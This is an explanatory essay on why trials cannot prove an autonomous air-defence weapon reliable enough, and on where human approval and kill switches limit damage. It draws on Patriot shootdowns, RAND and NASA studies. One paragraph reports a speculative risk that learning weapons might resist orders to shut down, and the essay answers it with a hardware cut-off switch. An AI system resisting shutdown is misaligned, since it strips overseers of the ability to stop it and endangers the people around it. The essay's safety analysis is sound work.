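After n independent trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Stage one of the air-defence system has 6,000 friendly tracks, which gives an upper bound of 500 wrong engagements per million tracks. Adding stage two lowers the bound to about 31 per million, still 31 times the requirement. Meeting the requirement of one per million would take 3 million friendly tracks without a wrong engagement. Ten units would need about eight years to collect them. Sixty units would need 500 days, but the force would have to field every unit it had meant to hold back until the requirement was proven.

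The bound of 31 wrong engagements per million tracks means that a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of completing the trial without a wrong engagement. It is not an estimate of the system's true rate, which might be zero, and it does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate is below 31 per million.

### Bad weapons that pass

The same reasoning gives the chance that a bad weapon gets through both stages without a failure. A weapon that fails at ten times the required rate would average 0.96 wrong engagements in 96,000 tracks, and the chance of it having none is e^(−0.96), or 38 percent.

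| True rate of wrong engagements | Chance of none in both stages | Average time between them with 60 units |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the required rate | 91% | 167 days |
| 3 times the required rate | 75% | 56 days |
| 10 times | 38% | 17 days |
| 31 times | 5% | 5 days |
| 100 times | 0.007% | Under 2 days |

The two stages are worth having because they would almost certainly expose a weapon that fails at 100 times the allowed rate, but they are poor at detecting one that fails at ten times the allowed rate. Suppose the force initially thinks it is equally likely to have bought this second weapon or one that fails at exactly the allowed rate. If neither stage produces a failure, the force should still put the chance that it has the worse weapon at about 30 percent.

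A longer trial creates the opposite problem, because good weapons become more likely to fail it. A system that exactly meets the requirement has only a 5 percent chance of completing 3 million tracks without a wrong engagement. To have a 90 percent chance, its rate of wrong engagements would need to be about 28 times lower than required. The force could decide beforehand to tolerate one wrong engagement, but it would then need about 4.7 million tracks to support the same claim, and that engagement might destroy one of its own aircraft.

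### Why testing runs out of time

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli did this kind of arithmetic for software that people's lives depend on, such as aircraft controls. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about 10 billion hours to failure on average. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a single copy to fail. With 10,000 copies the wait would be 114 years, and such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

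The air-defence requirement is much easier. With about four friendly tracks an hour, one wrong engagement per million tracks means one per unit every 240,000 hours, or roughly 27 years. Butler and Finelli would class that as moderate reliability, which testing can sometimes establish, but proving it takes longer than the force wants to wait.

Repairing faults as they appear reduces the testing needed by less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined failure data from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. This happens because faults that cause frequent failures show up early and get fixed, leaving those that rarely cause failures.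 In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the repair records of six experimental programs to estimate when each would meet the one-in-a-billion standard. Finding the last bug that had to be fixed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. These estimates assume every repair works and introduces no new fault.

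Another hope was that engineers could combine several moderately reliable programs into a very reliable one. Separate teams would write three versions, and the system would follow the majority. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, the chance of two given versions failing together in any hour would be one in 10 billion. If the true chance were one in 10 million, a hundred years of testing would probably still not reveal a joint failure, and testers who assumed independence would greatly overestimate the system's safety.

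An experiment had already contradicted the assumption that failures are independent. Researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. The same caution applies to multiplying the failure rates of an air-defence weapon's safeguards, because their failures were linked when the Patriot shot down the Tornado.

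The best-known version of the argument is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report on driverless cars by Kalra and Paddock. Human drivers in the United States had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The report calculates that a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they did no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

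That figure is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same 100 cars, because the method requires about 96 deaths. For air defence, it would require about 96 wrong engagements, and a system that exactly met its requirement would take 44 years of full fielding to produce them, which is longer than any force would wait.

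Supporters of autonomous weapons sometimes argue that they make fewer mistakes than people do, but showing this takes even more evidence. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing driverless cars to be 20 percent safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, and showing a 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion. By their formula, if air-defence batteries with a human in the loop made one wrong engagement per million friendly tracks, showing that the autonomous system was 20 percent better would take about 124 million tracks, or 56 years with all 60 units. It is therefore almost impossible to prove by trial that the weapon makes slightly fewer fatal mistakes than people, though it is easier to test a claim that it makes far fewer.

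Trials for lesser harms can be much shorter. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same 100 cars could complete the minimum mileage for injuries in two months. Similarly, an air-defence trial can provide a good deal of evidence about errors that occur once in a thousand tracks, such as a wrong label that the software soon corrects. It is less certain how much testers can learn from those errors about the rare fatal ones.

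Regulators have dealt with the limits of testing in different ways. According to Littlewood and Strigini, civil aviation authorities set no numerical requirement for software errors because no method could show that a program met one. They relied instead on guidelines for good practice. British nuclear guidance allowed numerical claims, but not the claim that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the test results. A designer who needed a lower risk had to add a separate safeguard. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, also recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

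### Adding what people already believe

The rule of three uses only evidence from the trial. Engineers already know something about the weapon before the trial starts, and Bayesian statistics lets them include that knowledge. The assessor starts with a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as results arrive.

Littlewood and Strigini began with an observer who has no useful prior knowledge and treats every failure rate as equally likely. After a system has run without failure for a time t₀, this observer's probability that it will run without failure for a further time t is

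**t₀ / (t₀ + t)**

When t equals t₀, the formula gives one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of failing within the next 1,000. The same formula works for friendly tracks instead of hours. After 96,000 friendly tracks without a wrong engagement, this observer would give the system even odds of handling another 96,000 without one, and about a 4 percent chance of getting through its first year of full fielding without one.

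Few engineers know so little about a weapon they have built, but their prior knowledge would have to supply nearly all the evidence. This model can express that knowledge as a number of clean tracks already seen. To meet the requirement after a trial of 96,000 tracks, it would have to be equivalent to about 2.9 million. In a similar example from Littlewood and Strigini, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only 1,000 must more or less believe in the million hours before the test begins.

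A developer's record is one possible source of such a belief. If all n systems built with a development method have been sufficiently reliable, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next will also be reliable at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, that is six in seven. This assumes that the next system resembles the earlier ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure that resemblance.

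Expert judgement is another source, but estimates for the space shuttle show how unreliable it can be. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the shuttle Challenger, which killed its crew of seven. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

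Shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last launch, but that record could not have settled the disagreement. By the rule of three, it rules out only a risk above about 1 in 8 per flight. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79 percent chance of 24 safe flights. The programme ended in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate than to the managers'. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million.

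NASA officials also misread their test results. Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* recounts that tests had repeatedly shown erosion in the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and that officials took the seals' survival as a sign of resilience. Feynman compared this to taking comfort from the first safe shot in Russian roulette. An air force could make the same mistake by recording a crew's last-moment cancellation of a wrong launch as proof that its safeguards worked.

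Optimistic priors are also convenient for managers who already believe in a weapon, because they can tell themselves that it needs less of a trial. *Testing and Evaluation of Military Systems in a High Stakes Environment* (Moyer, 2010) described heavy pressure on American military programmes to shorten testing, since that is an easy way to recover lost time and money.

Conservative Bayesian inference tries to limit this danger. The assessor does not supply a full set of prior probabilities, only one statement that the evidence can support, and then assumes the worst about everything the statement leaves open. Suppose design reviews and experience with similar weapons justify 90 percent confidence that the air-defence system is at least ten times better than required. The worst case puts that 90 percent at exactly 0.1 wrong engagements per million tracks, and the other 10 percent just above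 the limit of one per million, where a clean trial is least likely to expose a bad system. After N million clean tracks, the assessor's confidence that the system meets the requirement is

**0.9e^(−0.1N) / (0.9e^(−0.1N) + 0.1e^(−N))**

This method reaches 95 percent confidence at about 830,000 clean tracks, far fewer than 3 million but still more than eight times what the two stages provide. Those stages would raise the assessor's confidence only from 90 percent to just under 91. The reduction also depends heavily on the opening statement. An assessor who starts with 50 percent confidence in it would need about 3.3 million tracks, more than the rule of three requires. The method makes favourable assumptions visible, but it can't establish whether the 90 percent was justified, and NASA's managers would presumably have offered a higher figure.

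### Getting more out of each test

Testers can also reduce the amount of testing they need through importance sampling, which makes difficult conditions more common in the trial than in service and then corrects for the difference. Suppose crowded skies account for 1 percent of friendly tracks in service and half of those in the trial. These tracks are then 50 times as common in the trial as in service, so each wrong engagement on one counts as a fiftieth of a failure.

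The method helps when testers know where the failures are. If every wrong engagement happened in a crowded sky, one per million tracks overall would mean 100 per million crowded-sky tracks, and 30,000 of those tracks without a failure would be enough to rule out a higher rate. If some happened when the sky was nearly empty, testers would have moved their effort away from conditions that mattered. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar correction, which requires that testers know how the mix of tasks in the trial differs from the mix in use, and that there is a limit on how under-represented any task can be. Testers can't correct for a condition that never occurs in the trial.

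Simulation could, in theory, shorten testing the most. An air-defence unit sees a new friendly track about every 14 minutes, but a computer that could process a simulated one in a tenth of a second would get through 3 million in three and a half days. Butler and Finelli calculated that, at a tenth of a second per test, testers could show in 1.3 years that a slow system, receiving one input a day, meets their one-in-a-billion standard. They doubted that many real systems would benefit so much, partly because slower systems usually need more computing time for each input. Testers must also check whether each answer was right.

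The larger difficulty is that a simulator contains only what somebody put into it. A simulator that models each radar separately would never produce the Patriot's ghost tracks. Three million simulated tracks without a failure would therefore bound the failure rate only in the simulator, and testers would have to judge how well that bound applies to real airspace. They can inform that judgement by checking whether the simulator reproduces past accidents and predicts the results of live trials, at least for the more common errors.

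Instead of sampling, testers can deliberately search for faults. They might place two radars close together, switch off an aircraft's IFF and have it descend towards the battery. A computer could also vary thousands of simulated flights and keep adjusting those that came closest to causing a launch. A deliberate search is probably the quickest way to find serious faults, and the combinations from a fault tree or STPA are a good place to start. But it doesn't produce a failure rate, because a fault the testers find may be extremely rare in service, and if they find nothing, they may just have looked in the wrong places. They can plant known faults to see how many they find, although planted faults are likely to be easier to find than ones nobody imagined.

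A bridge that carries twice its rated load will also carry the rated load, so one severe test covers many milder ones. The same is not true of software, because a program that handles 200 tracks at once may still fail on a particular arrangement of 37. Littlewood and Strigini therefore regarded stress testing of software more as a debugging aid than as a measure of reliability.

Li and colleagues instead ask how likely the next failure is to be of a kind that testers have not seen before. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. The classic method, the Good-Turing estimator, divides the number of species caught exactly once by the total number of animals caught. If 40 of 1,000 animals are the only ones of their species caught so far, the chance that the next will belong to a new species is about 4 percent.

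Ordinary versions of the estimate are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. A developer who keeps checking the result until it looks good will stop too early more often than the stated confidence allows. Li and colleagues devised an upper bound that remains valid however often the developer checks it. They tried it on about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI agents writing software, with the failures sorted into 538 types. The bound was meant to hold throughout at least 95 percent of tests, and it held throughout 97.3 percent of 1,000 simulated tests of 3,000 sessions each.

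That experiment took about 3,000 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new type of failure was below 10 percent, whereas the air-defence requirement is one in a million. In a trial without any failures, every type of failure is still unseen, so the chance of an unseen type is the failure rate. The rule of three already gives about the best bound on that rate that any statistical method can give. The experiment's method would be more useful for lesser errors. Testers could sort wrong labels and cancelled launches into types and keep testing until new types became rare.

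Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for how much harm a failure does. They point out that if a failure too rare to detect could cause unlimited damage, no amount of sampling can put a limit on the expected damage. A single unit with 16 interceptors can do only so much damage before it runs out, so the force can calculate that worst case even when it can't calculate how often it would happen.

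### Why the assumptions fail in war

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and 96,000 friendly tracks amount to far fewer than 96,000 independent trials. Two units may follow the same aircraft. Every unit runs the same software, and units in the same area share the weather, the airspace plan and any enemy jamming that day. If failures depend mainly on conditions that last a day and affect every unit, the two stages amount to 120 trials, one for each day, and the upper bound is one day with a failure in every 40, no matter how many units are added.

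A system might fire on friendly aircraft whenever a certain condition arises, such as a large formation returning through heavy radio interference. If that condition arises at random about once every two years, there is an 85 percent chance that it will not arise during a 120-day trial, whether the trial has two units or 60. With more units, more of them would fire on friendly aircraft when the condition did arise, which Scharre calls "mass fratricide".

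The other assumption is that the trial resembles actual use, but a weapon may be tried in peacetime and then used in war. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody knew how to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

Suppose the air-defence system makes 0.1 wrong engagements per million friendly tracks in normal conditions and 500 per million when an enemy jams IFF replies. In a peacetime trial without jamming, it would have a 74 percent chance of completing 3 million tracks without a failure. If it did, the force could fairly claim to have met the requirement for those conditions. If an enemy then jammed the replies from 1 percent of tracks, the overall rate would rise to 5.1 per million, about five times the limit.

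An enemy that noticed the effect would jam more than 1 percent of the tracks. If it jammed 20 percent, the rate would be about 100 per million, and 60 units would attack a friendly aircraft more than once every two days. Combat experience is a better guide than peacetime trials, but it has the same weakness. The Patriots may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times in 2003, but only in one campaign, against an opponent with few ways to interfere.

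## Choosing where the human decides

No affordable trial can rule out a rare but severe failure, so a force also needs to limit the damage when one happens. The amount of damage depends largely on the human overseer's role and on how many attacks the weapon can make before that person stops it.

### Three roles for a person

Scharre divides the human's part in an attack into three roles. The essential operator performs a task the weapon can't work without, such as steering it. The moral agent judges whether an attack is justified, for example whether destroying a radar is worth the danger to people living nearby. The fail-safe steps in when the weapon malfunctions or when circumstances differ from what people expected.

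On 17 April 1999, the weapons officer of an F-15E over Serbia filled all three roles. The aircraft had launched a guided weapon at coordinates that were supposed to mark an early-warning radar, and the officer was steering it using the picture from a sensor in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and nothing identifiable as a radar.

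Better automation gradually removes the need for an essential operator. A satellite-guided bomb steers itself, but the crew can still call off the attack if the bomb has a data link and they can see the target. People can also do much of the moral agent's work beforehand by deciding where a weapon may operate and what it may attack. But they can't write a rule in advance for a failure that nobody has imagined. The fail-safe role matters most for these failures, because a person on the spot can draw on knowledge that nobody built into the machine.

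The best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when a new warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Doctrine required him to report an attack. He thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, so he reported a malfunction instead. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. Petrov could compare the warning with some idea of how a nuclear war would probably start, which the software could not do. An air-defence crew looking at a single fast-moving symbol has much less to reason from.

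### How approval separates one failure from the next

When a weapon fires automatically, a fault that causes one wrong launch can cause another as soon as the launcher is ready. A weapon with a human in the loop has to wait for approval between launches. Scharre compares the person to the circuit breakers that suspend trading on a stock exchange. In Perrow's terms, requiring approval loosens the coupling between one attack and the next.

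The person may well fail to prevent the first wrong attack. Crews were at the controls when Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, but the losses came more than a week apart. Scharre credits the crews for this and thinks a fully autonomous Patriot could have destroyed far more aircraft. That is plausible, though two cases can't prove it. The Tornado's flight path and missing IFF reply were an unlucky combination that ended with that aircraft, so an automatic battery might also have fired only once that night. But unlike the crews, it would have remained ready to fire on the next aircraft that fitted the same pattern.

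A pause between attacks helps only if the operator learns something during it. A radio call that a friendly aircraft has gone down might arrive within a minute or not for an hour. Until then, an operator who believed the first false missile alert has no particular reason to doubt the second. Approval can also become a habit. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiation-therapy machine that halted often and gave unhelpful error messages. Its operators got used to pressing "P" to proceed, dozens or hundreds of times a day, and one of them unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses.

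### A simple model of damage potential

Damage potential depends in Scharre's account on the warhead and type of target, the time to stop the weapon, its speed of attack, its ammunition and its reach. A rough model needs only three of these. If M is the number of interceptors in the magazine, r the firing rate and T the time from the first wrong launch until someone stops the weapon, then

**wrong engagements per unit = the smaller of M and r × T**

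Each unit of the invented air-defence system has 16 interceptors and can launch one every 10 seconds. Suppose a crew needs 60 seconds to recognise a failure and stop it. With a human on the loop, the unit launches six interceptors before the crew stops it. With a human out of the loop, it launches all 16 because nobody stops it. With a human in the loop, the unit waits for approval after every launch, so if the crew approves one wrong attack and then realises the mistake, it launches only one.

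| Human control | One unit | Stage one (2 units) | Stage two (10 units) | Full fielding (60 units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | 1 | 2 | 10 | 60 |
| On the loop | 6 | 12 | 60 | 360 |
| Out of the loop | 16 | 32 | 160 | 960 |

The columns for several units assume that a single cause makes them all fail at once. On that assumption, 60 units with a human in the loop can do no more damage than 10 with a human on the loop. A force that wants to field more units without raising the worst case could therefore require human approval of each attack for longer.

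All these figures are upper bounds. They assume that every unit starts with a full magazine, fires as fast as it can and doesn't reload, and that each interceptor goes to a different friendly aircraft. Ordinary traffic would have too few aircraft for that, since a unit detects a new one only about every 14 minutes, and neighbouring units would often fire at the same one. The bounds are closest to the actual figures when a large formation is overhead.

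The figure of one wrong engagement with a human in the loop is the most fragile, because an operator who keeps approving for the full 60 seconds allows six, as many as an operator who only watches. The 60 seconds is also an assumption, and it matters a good deal because every ten seconds of delay uses one more interceptor per unit, or 60 across the force. After two and a half minutes, the units have no interceptors left to fire.

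Accidents with other complex machines suggest that a minute may be optimistic. The Apollo 13 astronauts heard a bang when an oxygen tank exploded, yet they and ground control took 17 minutes to trace the cause. In 2009 the pilots of Air France Flight 447 recognised within 11 seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings, but they misunderstood what the aircraft was doing and discovered their error too late to avoid a crash that killed all 228 people aboard. An air-defence crew has an easier job in one respect, since it can cease fire without knowing what went wrong, but doing so is frightening if some of the missiles on the screen might be real.

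The model also shows that weapons can't be ranked by danger from the type of human control alone. Nobody supervises a Harpy in flight, but it carries a single warhead and can hit only one wrong target. A crew that notices a fault can also stop launching more. Scharre compares it with a hypothetical drone that has the same seeker, carries several missiles and stays airborne for 8 to 24 hours. If the seeker mistook friendly radars for enemy ones, the drone could attack them one after another, possibly over thousands of miles. If it had to send a picture of each target to a controller before firing, the number of wrong targets would fall to about one.

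### Why a whole fleet can fail together

In August 2026, every freezer in the supermarket at Fort Huachuca, an Army base in Arizona, went into defrost mode on the same night, and the store lost all its frozen stock. Other American bases reported refrigeration failures at about the same time. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon’s freezer mystery holds a warning about military AI* treated this as a lesson about military automation. It is a good illustration because a store can easily move food from one broken freezer to another, but not when they all fail together.

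Identical software makes this kind of failure possible in weapons. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues warned in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018) that autonomous machines with the same design and training are likely to have identical failure modes. Writing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon, they raised the possibility of "coherent failures", in which machines across an entire force go wrong in the same way, possibly at the same moment.

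A shared flaw causes a simultaneous failure only if something triggers it in every unit at once. If the flaw appears only when an aircraft descends at a certain angle without an IFF reply, 60 units will probably meet that condition on different days, and the force may have time to react after the first loss. But an overnight software update, a midnight change of IFF codes that the software handles wrongly, or jamming across a whole theatre could trigger a flaw in all of them together.

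Independent failures and failures with a common cause can produce the same average number of wrong engagements. Suppose a human is on the loop and each of the 60 units has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, one unit fails about every 17 days and makes up to six wrong engagements. If they all have the same cause, nothing happens for an average of 1,000 days, and then all 60 units fail and make up to 360. Both cases average up to 0.36 wrong engagements a day. Adding units spreads the risk only if the faults are independent, because a common fault does more damage in a larger fleet. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a similar result in a mathematical model of software agents that share one AI model, where the cost of a bad update does not average out across the fleet.

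Human crews offer some protection because they differ. Even if all 60 units requested approval to fire at friendly aircraft in the same minute, some crews would probably refuse. If each crew had an even chance of approving, independently of the others, about 30 would approve, and the chance of all 60 approving would be about one in a billion billion. Real crews are less independent than that because they have had the same training and are looking at the same symbol from the same software. A force whose doctrine is to trust the machine therefore loses some of this protection.

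A force might seek the same diversity from machines by having a second program check the first. The second program may catch some errors, but evidence from ordinary software suggests that the two would tend to fail on the same cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Nogueira and colleagues gave 224 programming problems to twelve AI models. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A majority vote among five programs captured less than half of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. Programming exercises differ greatly from air defence, but the result agrees with older experiments on programs written by people.

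### When communications are lost

A supervisor who isn't beside the weapon depends on a link to it, and the weapon needs a setting for what to do when the link fails. Scharre describes three possibilities for uncrewed vehicles:

- Fail-safe: the vehicle attacks only targets that a person has already approved. It may defend itself by jamming or other non-lethal means.
- Fail-dangerous: the vehicle still attacks only approved targets, but it may also use limited lethal force against whatever is attacking it.
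- Fail-deadly: the vehicle may find and attack new targets without approval, and may use lethal force to defend itself.

(Fail-safe is here the name of a setting, and has nothing to do with whether anyone is filling the human role of that name.)

An enemy can exploit any of these settings by jamming. Jamming stops a fail-safe weapon from attacking anything new, and it lets the enemy choose when a fail-deadly weapon loses its human supervisor. If crews were supervising the 60 air-defence units remotely and the units were set to fail-deadly, cutting the links would raise the upper bound on wrong engagements from 360 to 960.

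Scharre thinks the fail-dangerous compromise may be justified for uncrewed vehicles that would otherwise be easy targets, but it depends on the weapon recognising an attack on itself. A self-defence rule would not have saved the Tornado destroyed by a Patriot, because the Patriot fired in self-defence at what its software had classified as a missile coming for its radar. Scharre acknowledges that fail-deadly can occasionally be the least bad choice, because a defence that stops firing under jamming may lead to more friendly deaths than one that makes mistakes.

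Physical access to the weapon avoids much of this difficulty. At least 30 countries have defensive weapons that can fire automatically under human supervision, and according to Scharre they use these weapons on crewed ships, vehicles and bases. The controls are wired to the weapon, so an enemy can't jam them by radio, and if they stop working somebody can disable the weapon by hand. A remote supervisor can stop the weapon only through software, so an enemy might use a single hack both to make the weapon fire and to block the order to stop.

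*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) adds a more speculative danger, that weapons might resist orders to shut down. In its hypothetical example, commanders try to recall a unit after a crisis has eased. The danger seems remote for a weapon like the Phalanx, which follows fixed rules, but less remote for one that learns. The precaution for both is much the same: a switch that cuts power to the launcher without going through the weapon's software.

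The switch also has to be within reach. A crew member in the control cabin might use it within seconds. A technician who had to drive out to an unattended launcher would take more than two and a half minutes, and by then the magazine would be empty. A weapon that stops responding to commands is a serious problem even if it hasn't fired at anyone, because nobody can safely go near it. Scharre credits John Borrie, a disarmament researcher, with comparing such a weapon to a mad guard dog. If the weapon were an air-defence unit, the airspace around it would have to be closed.

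### C-RAM's two checks

C-RAM, the gun that shoots down incoming shells, combines automatic and human checks. Many of the bases it protects have busy airfields, so the software tracks friendly aircraft and marks a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each one more precisely and reliably than a person could. Before authorising the shot, the operator confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way.

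The operator's job is small enough to do in the short time available because the software has done everything else. Scharre thinks that the system could in theory work safely by itself and that the Army kept the operator for situations nobody had foreseen. He also points out that its designers were working after the Patriot shootdowns, when the appeal of a double check must have been obvious.

The two checks protect against different mistakes, but they aren't fully independent. If the radar fails to detect an aircraft, the software draws no sector around it, and an operator who relies on the same display won't see it either. C-RAM also has an easier identification problem than a missile battery, because a mortar shell doesn't look much like an aeroplane, whereas a fighter in a steep descent can look quite like a missile. In the invented air-defence system, automatic sectors would work well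 for aircraft already known to be friendly. They would do little for an aircraft whose IFF has failed, as the Tornado's had, unless the unit had other information, such as the day's flight plans.

### The military case against approving each attack

Requiring approval for each attack takes time, and in some battles the delay would be very harmful. Suppose 16 missiles are approaching one air-defence unit, which must launch at all of them within two and a half minutes. It can do this if it fires automatically. If a single operator takes 20 seconds to check each missile, the unit launches only seven times and nine missiles arrive unopposed. An attacker can therefore get missiles through without defeating the interceptors, by sending more than the operator can check in time.

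Those nine missiles could easily do more damage than a wrong engagement. A warship may have several hundred people aboard, while a fighter has one or two, though an airliner can also carry hundreds. A hurried operator may also add little safety. Scharre argued in 2016 that teams of people and computers played better chess than computers alone, but not when players had only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, because at that speed the person contributed nothing and could introduce errors. He saw the same problem in saturation attacks, which send more missiles or rockets than a crew can handle, and thought supervised automatic defences were clearly valuable against them.

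The argument depends on how long a check takes. If the operator needs only five seconds, most of the checking can happen while the launcger gets ready for its next shot, and the unit misses one missile instead of nine. A larger crew could share the work. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, but it would let commanders waive the rule and would exempt time-critical defensive systems altogether. So even a proposal meant to keep people involved would not guarantee a human decision during a saturation attack. Five seconds also gives an operator enough time to look at a screen, but not to call headquarters about a doubtful track.

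The case for automatic fire is therefore strongest when a weapon defends the place where its crew sits, the attack will be over in minutes and nearly everything in the air is hostile. A ship under missile attack in open water meets these conditions. The case is weak for a battery that faces an occasional missile beneath a busy air corridor, which was roughly the Patriots' position in Iraq. It is also weak for weapons that target people. Scharre notes that attackers on foot are so much slower than missiles that waiting for approval makes little difference.

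Jamming is a separate argument for removing the human, and it applies mainly to drones and other weapons far from their operators. ARI calls the loss of communications the strongest operational case for doing so, because a weapon without autonomy stops being useful once it loses its link. Horowitz told Schneider that autonomy over the last stretch of a flight becomes absolutely necessary in heavy electronic warfare. Ukrainian drone pilots have tried fibre-optic cables several kilometres long as an alternative, but a cable can break or an enemy can cut it. A side that insisted on a live link for every attack would lose many drones to jamming and might have to send people in their place.

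ARI also points out that these are the conditions in which the human fail-safe is missing, so the same facts support both sides. Jamming doesn't make an autonomous weapon necessary if a person can choose the target before the link fails, as with a tank the pilot has already picked out or a fixed target such as a bridge. The difficult cases are mobile targets that nobody has found yet, in places where no radio works.

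Scharre doubted that there were many such places. Jam-resistant radios have limited range and bandwidth, but they could carry a small picture of a target to a controller in a nearby crewed aircraft, who could approve the attack. This plan is reasonable for an air force with expensive drones and crewed aircraft to accompany them, but it looks less practical for an army that uses cheap drones in large numbers. The war in Ukraine has made such armies much harder to ignore than they were in 2016. Scharre also thought it strange to cut the link deliberately to keep hackers out, because malware could still get in during maintenance and nobody could then call the weapon back.

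For the hypothetical air-defence system, jamming is a poor reason to give up human control. Its crews can sit beside their launchers, so if they lost contact with headquarters they would lose information but could still stop firing. Saturation is a good reason to give them an automatic mode for attacks too big for them to approve each shot.

That mode could have limits of its own. The crew might authorise four launches at a time, within a chosen sector of the sky, after which the unit would wait for them to renew permission. A related rule in the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive, which Sparrow and colleagues reproduce, required a weapon to stop or request further input from its operator if it could not complete its attacks in the intended time. Against 16 missiles the crew would renew permission three times, about 40 seconds apart, which is far less work than 16 separate approvals.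 If the software had gone wrong, each unit would stop after four launches unless someone told it to continue, and the upper bound for 60 units would be 240 instead of 360. A crew that renewed permission out of habit would lose this protection, so the force has to test its crews as well as its weapon.

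## Testing whether operators catch the weapon's mistakes

Operators who can stop any attack may still fail to stop most of the wrong ones. Suppose the software in the invented air-defence system mistakes 10 friendly tracks per million for hostile ones, ten times the rate the force can accept. If operators stop 90 percent of those errors before a launch, one per million gets through and the system just meets its requirement. If they stop only 20 percent, eight per million get through, which means about 18 wrong engagements a year instead of two with all 60 units in service.

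For a machine that makes m errors per million friendly tracks, and operators who stop a share d of them,

**wrong engagements per million = m × (1 − d)**

Operators can't easily rescue a bad machine. If it made 100 errors per million, they would have to stop 99 percent of them.

### Why the operator is not a separate barrier

The share d can be much lower than an operator's general accuracy at identifying aircraft. An operator might be right about 90 percent of ordinary tracks and do far worse on the ones the software gets wrong, because the radar picture is misleading on those tracks. As in the Tornado shootdown, the operator may see little more than the data behind the software's error, with a hostile symbol added.

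To correct the software, an operator needs information the software didn't use, such as a flight plan, a radio call or a sense of what the enemy is likely to do. Suppose operators stop 95 percent of errors when they have such information and 10 percent when they don't. If they have it for half of the errors, they stop about 53 percent overall, and nearly five per million get through. To stop 90 percent, they would need it for 94 percent of the errors. Better communications and displays may therefore raise d more than better operators would.

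Errors are also so rare that operators get no practice at catching them. At 10 errors per million friendly tracks, a unit that follows 100 a day will have about one error every 1,000 days. If three crews share the shifts, each crew will encounter one about every eight years. By then most of its members will have moved to other jobs, having learned from experience that the software is right.

### What Hawley found in the Patriot crews

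John Hawley, the Army psychologist on whom Ding relied, led the Army's research into operator vigilance after the two shootdowns of 2003. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traced much of the trouble to the Patriot's automatic mode. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where misidentification was less likely and commanders would accept almost any risk. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft. Its automatic mode was also close to all or nothing, because it gave the crew few points at which they could influence a decision.

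When the Patriot entered service in 1984, Army guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used it against Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Scientists disputed how well it had worked, but the Army came away very confident. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no one had died. According to Hawley, the Army then taught crews to trust the system without question, and long periods without a visible error seemed to justify that trust.

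In 2004 the general in charge at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, asked how to get vigilance at the right time when the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thought nobody could rely on getting it. People are poor at watching a machine for hours when nothing happens, and when something does happen they must first work out what is going on, which can easily take the whole minute.

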